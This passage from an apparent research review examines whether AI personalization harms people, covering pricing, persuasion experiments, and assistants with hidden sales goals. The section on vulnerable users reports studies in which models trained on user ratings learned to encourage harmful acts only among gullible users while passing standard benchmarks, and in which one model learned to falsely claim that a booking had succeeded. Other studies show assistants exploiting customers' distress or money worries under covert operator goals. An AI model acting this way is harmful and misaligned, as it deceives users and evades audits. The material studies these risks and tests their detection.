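Theory allows a seller to divide its market in a way that benefits buyers as a group, but none of these studies found a clear case of it. Consumer surplus stayed about the same in the simulation where Liftago personalized only on waiting time, and the other results were losses of 2% to about 30%. These results suggest that sellers don't arrive at buyer-friendly divisions by accident. They don't show that personalization is worse in every case, since most employers and most taxi riders got better offers.

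These findings support the view that personalization is a matter of degree. A price cap removed most of the estimated loss at ZipRecruiter, and Liftago's riders stood to lose much more from the platform setting prices at all than from it personalizing them. However, the case for a general rule would need an estimate of the typical loss, and three markets are too few to provide one. There is almost no evidence for or against the claim that personalization creates a new kind of harm. None of the three studies tested whether a seller had charged someone more because of grief, illness or another vulnerability.

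The largest gap in this evidence is that it doesn't account for buyers' mistakes. All of these estimates, and the method that uses only prices and sales, measure a purchase's benefit by what the buyer was willing to pay, even if the buyer misjudged the product. When a lower price attracts new customers, the models count them as better off, even if some later regret the purchase. So when the measured loss is small, the real loss could be larger, or the errors could partly cancel out.

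Ordinary business records aren't enough to settle this. Of the employers who signed up with ZipRecruiter at $299, 42% did not stay another month. Presumably some had filled their vacancy and others were disappointed, but the data don't separate the two groups. A better study would randomly assign uniform and personal prices, then track how much buyers used what they bought and whether they would buy it again at that price. If regret were more common among people whose personal price was above the uniform one, that would be evidence that the system was charging them more because of their mistakes.

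## Does tailoring a message to one person make it more persuasive?

Persuasion offers a cleaner test of personalization than prices do. A researcher can randomly give some people a message tailored to them and others a generic message on the same subject, then compare how much each group's views change. *Microtargeting* means tailoring a persuasive message to a person's traits or beliefs.

Most of these experiments also have a control group that gets no persuasive message. Suppose people rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, and the average is 50 in the control group, 58 among those who read a generic message and 59 among those who read a tailored one. The tailored message moved opinion by 9 points, but the tailoring accounts for only 1 of those points. An AI system can therefore be very persuasive even if personal data add little.

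Tailoring can help an operator only if people differ in which argument persuades them most. If the same argument works best on everyone, the two sides of the inequality given earlier are equal.

### Early claims and a null result

Persuaders have long believed in tailoring a message to the listener. A textbook cited in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) calls this perhaps the most important lesson in the field. In 2024, Sandra Matz and colleagues seemed to confirm that it works when AI does the tailoring. They had ChatGPT match marketing, political and health messages to people's psychological profiles, such as personality or ideology. According to a summary in *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), people rated the matched messages as more persuasive, and the messages had more influence on outcomes such as willingness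 to pay or donate.

In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) found no such advantage in politics. GPT-4's messages changed people's opinions to a similar extent whether they were generic or tailored to people's attributes. Using more attributes, or different ones, made no difference. Hackenburg and Margetts suggested that the most persuasive case for a policy may depend little on who hears it, or that GPT-4 may have had a poor idea of what particular groups believe.

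Teeny and Matz warned against reading this as proof that AI can't personalize persuasion. Hackenburg and Margetts agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024). They had tested one model with one style of prompt, and thought their result might be a lower bound.

### A debate with GPT-4

The best-known evidence for tailoring comes from a debating experiment in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). In it, 900 people in the United States debated questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. A website randomly paired each participant with GPT-4 or another person. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

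Participants had 81.2% higher odds of ending up agreeing more with their opponent when that opponent was GPT-4 with their personal data than when it was a human without the data. On a simpler measure, GPT-4 with personal data moved opinion 0.36 points further than the human did, or 9% of the scale's range. GPT-4 without personal data raised the odds by 21.9% compared with a human, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

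The 81.2% combines the effect of replacing a person with an AI and the effect of giving the AI personal data. Only a comparison of GPT-4 with and without the data isolates the data's effect. Because of a calculation error, Salvi and colleagues first reported that the difference between these two versions was statistically significant. Their *Author Correction* (2026) gives a difference of 48.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6% (p = 0.07).

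Converting odds into percentage points requires a starting point. If half of participants would reach a given level of agreement after debating the plain GPT-4, raising the odds by 48.7% would increase that share to about 60%. The ends of the interval correspond to 49% and 69%. With only 150 debates for each version of GPT-4, the experiment is compatible with a large benefit from tailoring or with none. Anyone who still cites it as proof of a benefit is relying on the uncorrected result.

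### How tailoring compares with other ways to persuade

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran a far larger test in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, later published in *Science*. In it, 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 AI models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. The conversations averaged nine minutes, and participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after.

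Hackenburg and colleagues personalized the conversations in three ways:

1. They told the model how strongly the participant agreed at the outset and gave it the participant's written explanation.
2. They trained the model on data that included such explanations, along with nine demographic and political facts about each person.
3. They trained a second model on all this personal data to choose the reply most likely to persuade the participant.

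On average, personalization added 0.43 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64. No method added more than 1 point in any of the experiments. Other changes usually mattered more:

| Change | Added persuasion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Personal data about the participant | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, compared with a basic instruction to persuade | 2.29 |
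| Picking the reply with the highest predicted effect, open-source models | 2.32 |
| Picking the reply with the highest predicted effect, models such as GPT-4.5 | 0.63 |
| Conversation with GPT-4o instead of a 200-word message | 2.94 |
| Conversation with GPT-4.5 instead of a 200-word message | 3.60 |

For models that large companies had already trained extensively, picking replies by their predicted effect increased persuasion only slightly more than personalization did. But two versions of GPT-4o, of equal size and released about seven months apart, differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness, so ordinary training decisions can matter much more than personal data.

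Information seems to explain much of the variation in how persuasive models are. Models that made more checkable claims changed more minds, and those told to use facts did better than those told to appeal to the participant's moral values. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026) that expert human persuaders lose to AI for a similar reason. After coaching, the experts could match an AI only when it had to write at human speed and length. An AI doesn't need a profile of the listener to supply more facts than a person could.

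Even the unpersonalized chatbots were not strictly a uniform scheme, because they replied to what each participant typed and so could answer that person's objections. The 0.43 points are the effect of adding background data to a conversation that already responds to the individual. Some of the 3-point advantage of conversation over a fixed message may come from tailoring, though it could equally come from the extra time and information.

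Argyle and colleagues' results make the first explanation less likely. In May 2024 they ran two experiments with GPT-4 in the United States, one on immigration with 1,862 people and one on controversial topics in schools with 1,819. Some participants read a generic message and others read a tailored one. Two other groups had a six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 either argued for a position or prompted participants to give their own reasons for changing their minds. For the tailored message and both conversations, the researchers gave GPT-4 facts about each participant, such as their religion, income, occupation and party.

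The generic message did about as well as the tailored message and the conversation in which GPT-4 argued its case, although Argyle and colleagues had predicted that the generic message would do worst. The persuasive effects were mostly between 2.5 and 4 percentage points, and drawing out people's own reasons often had the weakest effect. The experiments could reliably detect differences of about 2 points, so they rule out a large average advantage from tailoring but would have missed one of half a point.

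Argyle and colleagues found that GPT-4's tailored and generic messages differed in wording but made much the same arguments. Tailoring might be more persuasive if the model found a different argument for each reader. Salvi and colleagues found no difference in style between GPT-4's replies with and without personal data, and they suspect that any advantage from the data came from which issues GPT-4 raised.

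Some studies find that personalization makes AI much more persuasive, and others find small effects or none. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) suggests that the findings conflict partly because researchers define personalization differently. Matching a sales pitch to someone's personality, as Matz and colleagues did, is a different task from adjusting an argument about immigration to someone's age and income.

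### Live advertisements on Meta's platforms

Survey researchers pay people for their attention, which advertisers usually can't do. In *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues (2026) used three AI models to write advertisements for a newspaper article and ran the best ones on Meta's platforms in the United Kingdom. They targeted women, men, adults aged 18–24 and adults over 55 separately. Some ads adapted their tone to the group, some added themes that might interest it, and some used details from the article that suited it. The table gives the percentage of people reached who liked, shared, saved or otherwise engaged with each ad.

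| Group | Picture only | Generic text | Adapted tone | Added themes | Selected details |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 26 | 21 | 27 | 26 | 25 |
| Men | 21 | 22 | 20 | 24 | 21 |
| Aged 18–24 | 24 | 20 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Over 55 | 13 | 19 | 14 | 20 | 19 |

None of the three kinds of tailoring had a significant overall effect. Adapting the tone significantly reduced engagement among older adults. Women engaged more with all the tailored ads than with the generic text, but they engaged as much with a picture alone as with the tailored ads, so the tailored text may only have put fewer of them off than the generic text did.

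People were also poor judges of what would work. In a separate survey of 800 people, men, women and young adults preferred the generic ad, though it had no clear advantage in the live test. Older adults thought others their age would like the ad with the adapted tone, which did worse with older adults. This is a reason to be cautious about experiments that ask people how persuasive a message seems.

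The live test measured engagement rather than changes of opinion or purchases. It also wasn't a true randomized experiment, because Meta split the audience into groups but let its algorithm choose which users in each group saw the ad. The results therefore reflect both the message and Meta's choice of audience.

When El Fraihi and colleagues ran more ads without telling Meta whom to target, the text affected who saw them. Men made up 62.7% of the people who saw the picture with no text, but only 54.4% when the text had a tone adapted to women. Tailoring could also backfire, as older adults made up 14% of the audience for the picture alone but only about 8% for ads that addressed them through tone or themes.

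Personalization can work by selecting the audience as well as by changing the message. A misleading loan advertisement could do more damage if a platform showed it mainly to people likely to fall for it, even if everyone sees the same wording. Experiments that assign messages at random cannot detect this effect, because they remove the platform's choice of audience.

### Eight weeks with a covertly persuasive chatbot

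Most of these studies measure the effect of one short encounter, whereas people may use the same assistant every day. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited registered voters in three American states to use it. After four weeks of normal use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups:

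- One group kept the ordinary chatbot.
- For eight weeks, a second group had a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation.
- A third group kept the ordinary chatbot for the eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

The covert chatbot shifted support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The single open conversation shifted it by 21 points. On a broader index of three questions, the covert chatbot's effect was statistically significant but about a tenth as large as the open conversation's.

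The main obstacle was that the covert chatbot had few chances to persuade. It mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people assigned to it never saw a mention, even after Velez and colleagues added features that encouraged talk about economics. Its remarks were also brief. But rarity doesn't explain everything. People whose earlier conversations offered more openings received over twice as many persuasive remarks as those with few openings, and they were no more persuaded.

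Users of the covert chatbot rated it as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them, and were a little less willing to keep using it or recommend it. A chatbot that argued harder might have changed opinions more, but it would probably have driven more people away. Personal data don't remove this trade-off if the person the chatbot is trying to persuade is also the one it annoys.

Both the covert and the open chatbot argued against each participant's existing view, and neither was compared with a chatbot that gave everyone the same argument, so the gap between 1 and 21 points doesn't measure the effect of tailoring. The experiment does show that, in ordinary use, whether a persuasive conversation happens at all can matter far more than the half-point that personal data might add.

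### What the experiments leave out

Most of these persuaders had only basic data, such as a person's age, job and party, which is very different from having years of their messages, purchases and searches. Hackenburg and colleagues went further by using people's own explanations of their views and still found a gain of less than 1 point, but they did not use records of past behaviour.

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested richer data on a more personal subject. They had 992 people discuss relationships with an AI model on five consecutive days. One version of the model remembered earlier conversations, a second had the participant's answers to a long survey about their personality, life events and hobbies, and a third had no personal data. Repeated use had more effect than personalization on how competent and useful people found the model and how close they felt to it. Personalization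 also affected how people sought advice and shared information. That could matter for persuasion later on, but the experiment didn't test whether the model could persuade people.

In a pilot for this study, Akbulut and colleagues noticed that the model sometimes heightened the emotion in a conversation, so they changed its instructions to prevent this. Researchers should protect participants in this way, but doing so makes the most worrying cases hard to test. An operator that profits from distress might not take the same precaution, so the results may understate what a hostile system could do.

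The persuaders in these experiments also did not learn from repeated attempts on the same person. They tailored their arguments using a profile or a record of what had persuaded others. The systems that worry Yeung would try one approach, see the person refuse, and try another. The covert chatbot ran for eight weeks, but it followed a fixed instruction and did not adjust its approach based on which remarks changed a user's mind.

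Tailoring may also be unusually difficult in politics. People hear political arguments from many sources and lose little by changing their minds. Someone deciding whether to take out a loan tonight has less time to hear the other side and more to lose, so a result about immigration policy is weak evidence of how tailoring would affect that decision.

A small average effect can also hide a large effect on a few people. An average gain of 0.43 points could mean that tailoring added 0.43 points for everyone, which few people would care about, or that it added 43 points for one person in a hundred and nothing for the rest. An experiment with 1,000 people in each group would include only about ten such people per group, and the researchers couldn't distinguish their responses from the others' unless they knew in advance who those people were.

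Some researchers have compared subgroups. Argyle and colleagues found no clear differences between types of message among people who started with liberal, neutral or conservative views. Velez and colleagues found a somewhat larger covert effect among people who trusted the chatbot, but the difference could have been chance. Neither team looked separately at people who were grieving, lonely or in debt, so a large effect on a vulnerable minority remains possible, though these studies provide no evidence of one.

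### Bearing on the three views

Calo's argument that a system can find and exploit one person's weakness is less convincing if tailored messages barely outperform generic ones. These experiments offer little support for the assumption that a profile gives an operator extraordinary power over the average person. But Calo was mostly concerned with sales, timing and moments of weakness, which the experiments hardly tested. The new-harm reading could still be right, though its defenders have yet to show the effect in practice. The results barely affect the autonomy argument, which doesn't depend on whether tailoring is effective.

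The evidence best supports the view that personalization is a matter of degree. More information, better training and longer conversations usually increased persuasion more than personal data did, and an operator can apply them to everyone. A rule against microtargeting would leave almost all of an AI system's measured persuasive power in place. Personalization may still be worthwhile for an operator that already has the data, since a small gain can add up over a very large audience. The 0.43 points are an average shift on an agreement scale, however, not the percentage of people who changed sides.

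On Bar-Gill's view, it matters whether a message corrects a mistake or creates one. Measuring shifts in opinion can't distinguish the two, because a decisive fact and a convincing falsehood can shift a person's opinion equally. Hackenburg and colleagues also checked 466,769 claims for accuracy. The training methods and prompts that made models more persuasive tended to make their claims less accurate, so the harm from creating mistakes can grow under a uniform scheme too.

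None of these experiments compared messages aimed at a person's preferences with messages aimed at their mistakes. Participants' explanations of their political views presumably contained both, and giving them to the model added less than a point. The result might differ when an assistant has a hidden sales goal and its user has just described a weakness and is about to spend money.

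## Do AI assistants single out vulnerable users?

People tell AI assistants about their debts, illnesses and family quarrels, so an assistant can learn about a user's vulnerabilities without a stored profile. This usually helps it give better advice. But if the operator wants something that the user doesn't, the same information could help the assistant work out whom to pressure and how.

### Learning to mislead 2% of users

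Developers can train an assistant on its users' ratings, such as a thumbs-up, as well as on ratings from paid reviewers. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a model learns from such ratings if some users reward bad advice. They simulated the users and ran the following cycle:

1. An AI model wrote tens of thousands of opening situations. In one set, a user in a therapy-style chat describes a temptation, such as taking drugs.
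2. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with ordinary safety training, replied.
3. A second copy of Llama played the user and rated the reply.
4. Williams and colleagues retrained the first model to make highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. They repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped rising.

In an experiment by Williams and colleagues, a model learned within a few rounds to encourage violence, theft and drug use when all the users liked encouragement. The researchers then made only some users "gameable", meaning willing to reward a harmful reply. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The descriptions of gameable users contained hints that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the model also learned to tell the groups apart without those hints.

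The model singled out vulnerable users because tailoring its responses earned better ratings, though nobody told it to look for them. Similarly, a seller makes more by charging customers different prices than by charging everyone the same price. Suppose 98 of 100 users give a thumbs-up only to sound advice and the other two give one only to encouragement. Giving everyone sound advice earns 98 thumbs-up and encouraging everyone earns two, but giving each user the response they prefer earns all 100.

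This illustrates Calo's argument that a personalized scheme can find one person's weakness. Training on paid reviewers' ratings carries less of this risk. A model usually knows nothing about the reviewer who will rate its reply, so it can learn only tricks that work on reviewers in general.

Standard tests did not detect the behaviour. Williams and colleagues ran public benchmarks for toxic language and *sycophancy*, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, and the model that had learned to target 2% of users scored the same as the original. The benchmarks average over standard questions, which presumably contained few of the cues that set off the harmful replies. An auditor who sampled users at random would also see good advice in 98 of every 100 conversations. Targeting only partly explains the unchanged scores, because they often didn't rise even when the model had learned to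 encourage everyone.

Safeguards had mixed results. Adding safety examples during training did little to reduce the harmful advice, even when they made up three quarters of the data. Williams and colleagues also had another AI model remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but not in a test where the assistant's booking tool failed and users reacted badly to being told. There, the model trained without the filter learned to claim that it had made the booking, while the one trained with it learned to talk users out of travelling. The model did not need to find a gullible user in this test, since no user could see that the booking had failed.

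Williams and colleagues simulated users rather than testing real ones, partly for ethical reasons, and they consider the simulated ratings realistic only for certain minorities of users. Their experiment shows that this kind of training can lead an assistant to target vulnerable users, but it doesn't show that any company's assistant does so.

### Giving the assistant a sales goal

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, tested 15 existing models, nine of them open-source and six from OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini families. They wrote 540 everyday choices between two options, covering 12 areas including health, travel and housing. In one, an airline customer asks whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund.

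For each decision, Jiang and colleagues first asked the model 20 times without a business goal and kept only the cases in which it clearly favored one option. They then made the other option the operator's goal, in instructions hidden from the customer. If the model then recommended that option more often, the increase would reflect the goal and not the model's own judgement.

Each customer message also disclosed one circumstance and was paired with an otherwise identical message that stated the opposite. For example, one customer wrote "Money is extremely tight for me right now", and the other wrote that money was not an issue. The other three pairs contrasted anxious customers with calm ones, customers who did not know the subject with customers who did, and customers who had nobody to ask with customers who had family and friends. With four pairs, five versions of the operator's instructions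 and two replies to each message, there were 619,600 replies in total.

Two AI models labelled whether each reply *pushes*, meaning it steers the customer toward the operator's goal, and whether it *exploits*, meaning it uses the disclosed circumstance as a reason or as pressure to accept. Praising the voucher as convenient would only be a push. One assistant began its case for the voucher with "Considering how tight things are right now", which is also exploitative. Two human annotators labelled 300 replies, and where they agreed with each other, the AI labels matched theirs about 96% of the time.

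Counting the exploitative replies to vulnerable customers would not be enough to show targeting, because an assistant can also use good fortune as a lever. It might tell a customer with no money worries that she can easily afford the premium plan. Jiang and colleagues therefore used a *difference-in-differences*, which subtracts one change from another:

targeting effect = (V with goal − V without goal) − (C with goal − C without goal)

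V is the share of replies that exploit the vulnerable statement, and C is the share that exploit its opposite. Suppose a goal raises V from 5% to 25% and C from 3% to 13%. V rises by 20 percentage points and C by 10, so the targeting effect is 10 percentage points. A goal that made the assistant pushier with both customers by the same amount would have a targeting effect of zero.

In the open-source models, a plainly stated goal raised the share of pushy replies from 13.9% to 54.1%. The table gives the targeting effects in percentage points. Under the "hidden" instruction, the assistant also had to conceal its goal and write like a neutral adviser. Under the "scored" instruction, it earned 100 points for each success and had to consider what the customer believed, wanted and feared.

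| Circumstance disclosed | Open-source, plain goal | Open-source, hidden goal | Open-source, scored goal | GPT and Gemini, plain goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distress | 6.7 | 0.4 | 11.6 | 8.7 |
| Lack of money | 10.4 | 10.2 | 15.8 | 9.0 |
| Little knowledge | −3.4 | −0.7 | −8.4 | −6.8 |
| Nobody to ask | 0.0 | −2.0 | −0.4 | −0.6 |

The assistants targeted some vulnerabilities. They usually promised distressed customers relief, and told customers short of money that the option would save them money or pay off later. One Gemini model, whose goal was to get a waiter to stop a ten-day course of antibiotics on day four, called the remaining pills "mostly just an expensive precaution". Another told an anxious customer with a head injury to sleep it off at home.

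The figures for little knowledge are negative, meaning that assistants used customers' claims to know the subject more often than their admissions of ignorance, perhaps because claims of expertise invite flattery. Customers with nobody to ask fared no worse than those with friends and family. Assistants therefore don't simply exploit any weakness a customer mentions.

The effects also depended on what the assistant was trying to get the customer to do. When the goal was to sell something more expensive or faster, distress had an effect of 14.5 points and lack of money only 5.7, presumably because a customer with plenty of money also gives the assistant an obvious sales argument. When the goal was to get the customer to skip a protection, such as a medical check, the effect of distress fell to 1.7 points and that of lack of money rose to 12.7.

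Results varied more between models than between users' circumstances. Fourteen of the 15 models followed the operator's goal, and 12 targeted distress or lack of money. GPT-6.1-sol, the one model that did not follow the goal, pushed in at most 2.1% of its replies under any instruction. GPT-5.4-mini pushed in 31.3% of replies under the plain goal, but its targeting effect for lack of money was −6.7 points. In one case, it advised a customer short of money against the $120 seat selection it was supposed to sell. Gemini-3.6-Flash pushed in 88% of replies, with targeting effects of 19.4 points for distress and 21.6 for lack of money. Since these are all commercial models, developers evidently can prevent much of this behaviour, but not all of them have.

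### How much comes from the goal

The plain goal raised pushing in the open-source models by about 40 points, while the largest targeting effect was about 10. The first figure covers every reply that steers the customer, and the second covers only the extra use of a disclosed weakness to do so. Because the figures cover different things and neither measures what customers lost, they don't show that the goal caused four fifths of the harm and targeting one fifth.

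As a rough comparison within one measure, about 34% of the open-source replies with no goal or a plain one pushed the customer, and 9% both pushed and exploited something the customer had disclosed. So only about a quarter of the pushes used a disclosure, and some of those used a strength such as wealth or knowledge. The other pushes were sales talk that the assistant could have given anyone. One Gemini model urged a calm customer to have spinal surgery without a second opinion, and it used nothing the customer had disclosed.

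These results fit the view that personalization is mostly a matter of degree. Removing the operator's goal would prevent most of the pushing and nearly all of the added exploitation, while a rule against using disclosures would leave most of the pushing in place. But an exploitative push might work better than a plain one, and we can't tell from the replies alone whether it does. We also can't tell from the targeting effect whether vulnerable customers received more pushes overall. Even a plain push can hurt them more, since losing $270 by taking the voucher matters more to someone who can't pay the rent.

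An operator can reach vulnerable people by choosing what to sell. In a further test by Wu and colleagues, a user in serious financial trouble asked for advice, and the assistant's instructions encouraged it to promote payday lenders if this was necessary for the user's benefit. Nine of ten models recommended the loans at least 60% of the time, while Claude 4.5 Opus almost never did. Every user in this test was in financial trouble, so the results don't show that the models target vulnerable people. Promoting payday loans reaches vulnerable people without such targeting, because wealthy people seldom ask for help with an urgent debt.

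The group of users that fares worse can also change with the task. In the flight test described earlier, most models recommended the expensive sponsored flight more often to better-off users. Wu and colleagues also had users ask for a particular flight and checked whether the assistant brought up a costlier sponsored one. When Llama-4 Maverick reasoned before answering, it brought up the sponsored flight with 53% of disadvantaged users and 31% of privileged ones. For Gemini 3 Pro, the figures were 66% and 93%. An operator that finds no bias against poorer users on one task therefore can't assume there is none on another.

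### What an outsider can detect

A regulator or consumer group would normally see the conversation but not the operator's instructions. Jiang and colleagues trained small AI models to detect exploitation from this limited view. These detectors told exploitative pushes from other pushes with about 79% accuracy from the reply alone, and 83% with the customer's message as well. General-purpose models without this training reached at most 62%, and guessing would score 50%.

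Most replies in practice are harmless, which makes detection harder. In a sample where 9% of replies were exploitative pushes, the best detector found about two thirds of them, and about a third of the replies it flagged were false alarms. Detectors also missed more cases among vulnerable customers than among their twins. Jiang and colleagues suggest that sympathetic replies also mention the customer's troubles, so comforting and pressuring replies can use mostly the same words.

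Detecting that an assistant pushed an option doesn't show that the operator caused it, because models sometimes push options without being given a goal. Detectors identified the operator's influence well when the operator had stated the goal plainly, but did little better than chance when the operator had told the assistant to hide it. Two human annotators judged 50 replies with hidden goals and were 56% and 66% accurate. The detectors improved greatly when their training data included hidden goals, but an auditor can't know in advance how each operator will hide one. An outsider may therefore be able to show that an assistant exploited a customer, but not that the company asked for it. Jiang and colleagues suggest that platforms could require operators to register their commercial goals.

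### Whether people follow the advice

Jiang and colleagues used fictional customers. Each scenario had two options and ended after one reply, so the customer could not push back, and the goal always went against the model's own recommendation. Experiments with real people can show how much such advice matters, but they haven't yet tested the same kind of targeting.

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people hypothetical decisions about purchases or personal conflicts. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, discussed them with one of three assistants, and rated them again. The first assistant tried to help, the second had a hidden aim of promoting a harmful option, and the third had the same kind of aim plus a list of psychological tactics.

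About 60% of financial decisions shifted toward a harmful option with either manipulative assistant, compared with roughly 30% with the helpful one. For personal conflicts, the figures were about 42% and 13%. The assistant with only a hidden objective did nearly as much harm as the one that also used manipulative tactics. Jiang and colleagues report that, in a version of the study published in 2026, a hidden objective raised the odds of choosing the inferior option five- to eightfold.

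Most participants still found the manipulative assistants helpful. In the financial decisions, only 13% of those who used the second assistant and 29% of those who used the third mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, though Sabour and colleagues did not directly ask about one.

Some evidence suggested that vulnerable people were easier to steer. Participants with lower self-esteem made more harmful financial choices (p = 0.03), and unemployed participants may have too, though the evidence for that was weaker (p = 0.08). Such a difference would leave vulnerable people worse off even if the assistant treated everyone alike. Sabour and colleagues excluded people whose physical or mental health put them at risk of distress, so they did not test the people most likely to suffer from manipulation.

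A much larger set of experiments also suggests that an AI's goal matters more than its tactics. For *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, researchers at Google DeepMind recruited 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. A control group read one-sided information cards, while the other two groups talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of promoting one side. In one of these two groups, the researchers also instructed it to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt.

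In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies contained such a tactic when the instructions called for it, compared with 8.8% when the model had only the goal. But the two versions did not differ significantly in how often people changed their minds or acted on their views. Both did better than the cards on most policy measures. For investments, the tactics helped the model strengthen opinions people already held, but didn't significantly increase the share who switched sides or staked part of their bonus. The health results were less consistent, and with only the goal, the model was less likely than the cards to strengthen an existing preference.

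This is a reason not to treat every exploitative reply in Jiang and colleagues' data as much more harmful than a plain push. Still, a generic appeal to fear differs from an argument built on something the customer has just confessed. To compare the two, an experimenter would need to give people with the same vulnerability either a plain push or one that exploits that vulnerability, and record what they choose, which is hard to do ethically with real distress and real money.

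Telling people about the manipulation seems to help. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people asked for advice from an assistant with a harmful hidden aim. Some had an interface that pointed out manipulative passages and the incentives behind them during the conversation. Their beliefs moved 78% less toward the assistant's aim than those of people without it. Such a tool would protect people whether or not the assistant had singled them out, but outside the laboratory it would first need to recognize the manipulation.

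### Memory and flattery

An assistant with memory can draw on what a user disclosed in earlier conversations. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) describes how a typical memory system saves short notes from a conversation, retrieves the relevant ones when the user returns, and adds them to the model's input. The paper's tests of three popular memory systems indicate that memory may increase sycophancy.

Jain, Park and colleagues measured the effect with real conversation histories in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025). Thirty-eight American college students used a chatbot for two weeks, each asking it 90 questions on average. The researchers then gave several models a series of personal dilemmas, with and without a student's history, and counted how often the model found no fault with the person asking.

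A short profile of the student, drawn from the history, increased such agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. It made no significant difference for GPT 5.1 or Llama 4 Scout, though the full history increased Llama's agreement by 25%. An invented conversation also raised agreement, by 15% for Llama and 9% for Gemini, so a long conversation can make a model more agreeable even if it contains no facts about the user.

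In a separate test of political explanations, models reflected students' opinions more closely only when they had correctly worked out those opinions, so that part of the effect depends on knowing the individual.

Flattery is also common without memory. Cheng (2026) reports in *Science* that when asked for personal advice, AI models approve of what users have done 49% more often than people do. Memory therefore seems to strengthen a general fault in some models, much as a customer's money worries gave some assistants an extra sales argument. Whether the flattery counts as optimization against users depends on why it persists. It does if a developer keeps it because agreeable assistants retain more subscribers, since the developer is then profiting at users' expense, but not if the developer has tried and failed to remove it.

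Jain and colleagues didn't test whether lonely or unwell users received more flattery than others, or whether anyone acted on it. The worry is greater if a developer also trains the model on users' ratings. Williams and colleagues point out that a user could then, perhaps unintentionally, teach an assistant harmful behaviour that appears only with that user's profile. Other people using the same assistant would see nothing wrong.

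### Agents that shop for the user

Some assistants now choose and buy things on a user's behalf. This could protect a vulnerable person, since software doesn't get anxious about a countdown timer, but software has its own weaknesses. *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges* (Cherep 2026) tested leading AI models on a task adapted from research on human decisions. *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans* (Dolan 2026) reports that the models reacted much more strongly than people do to small changes in how options were presented.

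If this holds in real shops, it weakens Calo's argument that a uniform manipulative design loses customers. Thousands of customers who send the same AI model to shop for them will share its weaknesses, so a seller could find one layout that works on the model and show it to everyone, without knowing anything about the customers themselves.

Personal data would matter again if agents bargained, because an agent that negotiates a price needs a rough estimate of the most its user would pay. If a seller got the agent to reveal that figure, the user would face something close to first-degree price discrimination, based on information she had given her own assistant.

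## Do personalized feeds harm users more than a common feed?

Hutchinson (2026), in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?*, reports that Australia's government is moving to make newest-first feeds the default on social media. Whether that would protect users depends on whether the harm comes from personalizing the feed or from the platform's goal in ranking posts.

### How a feed ranks posts

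Like Yahoo's news algorithm, a feed's ranking system predicts how one person will respond to each available post. According to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Twitter's algorithm in April 2023 predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replying, retweeting and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. TikTok's reportedly predicted how long a person would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment. A system can combine such predictions into one score for person i and post j:

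score(i, j) = w₁p₁(i, j) + w₂p₂(i, j) + …

Here p₁(i, j) is the chance of one response, such as a like, and w₁ is the weight the platform gives that response. Suppose a like counts for 1 and a reply for 10. A holiday photo with a 25% chance of a like and a 0.2% chance of a reply scores 0.27. A political insult with a 10% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reply scores 0.30, so it appears first.

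The weights express the platform's goal, and the predictions do the personalizing. A platform can change one without the other. There are three common ways to do without individual predictions:

- A *newest-first* or chronological feed shows recent posts from the accounts a person follows. The rule is uniform, although people who follow different accounts see different posts.
- A *most-popular* feed ranks posts by the average response of all users.
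- An *editor's choice* shows everyone what one person or team has picked.

Of the common feeds, only the most-popular feed always aims for engagement, though an editor may chase clicks too. The most-popular feed isn't always less harmful than a personalized one. Suppose two of three readers click on outrage 60% of the time and on gardening 20%, while the third clicks on outrage 10% of the time and on gardening 50%. Outrage has the higher average, 43% against 30%, so a most-popular feed shows it to all three, whereas a personalized feed shows the third reader gardening. If two readers preferred gardening and one preferred outrage, the most-popular feed would show everyone gardening and protect the reader drawn to outrage.

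### Systems that plan over many visits

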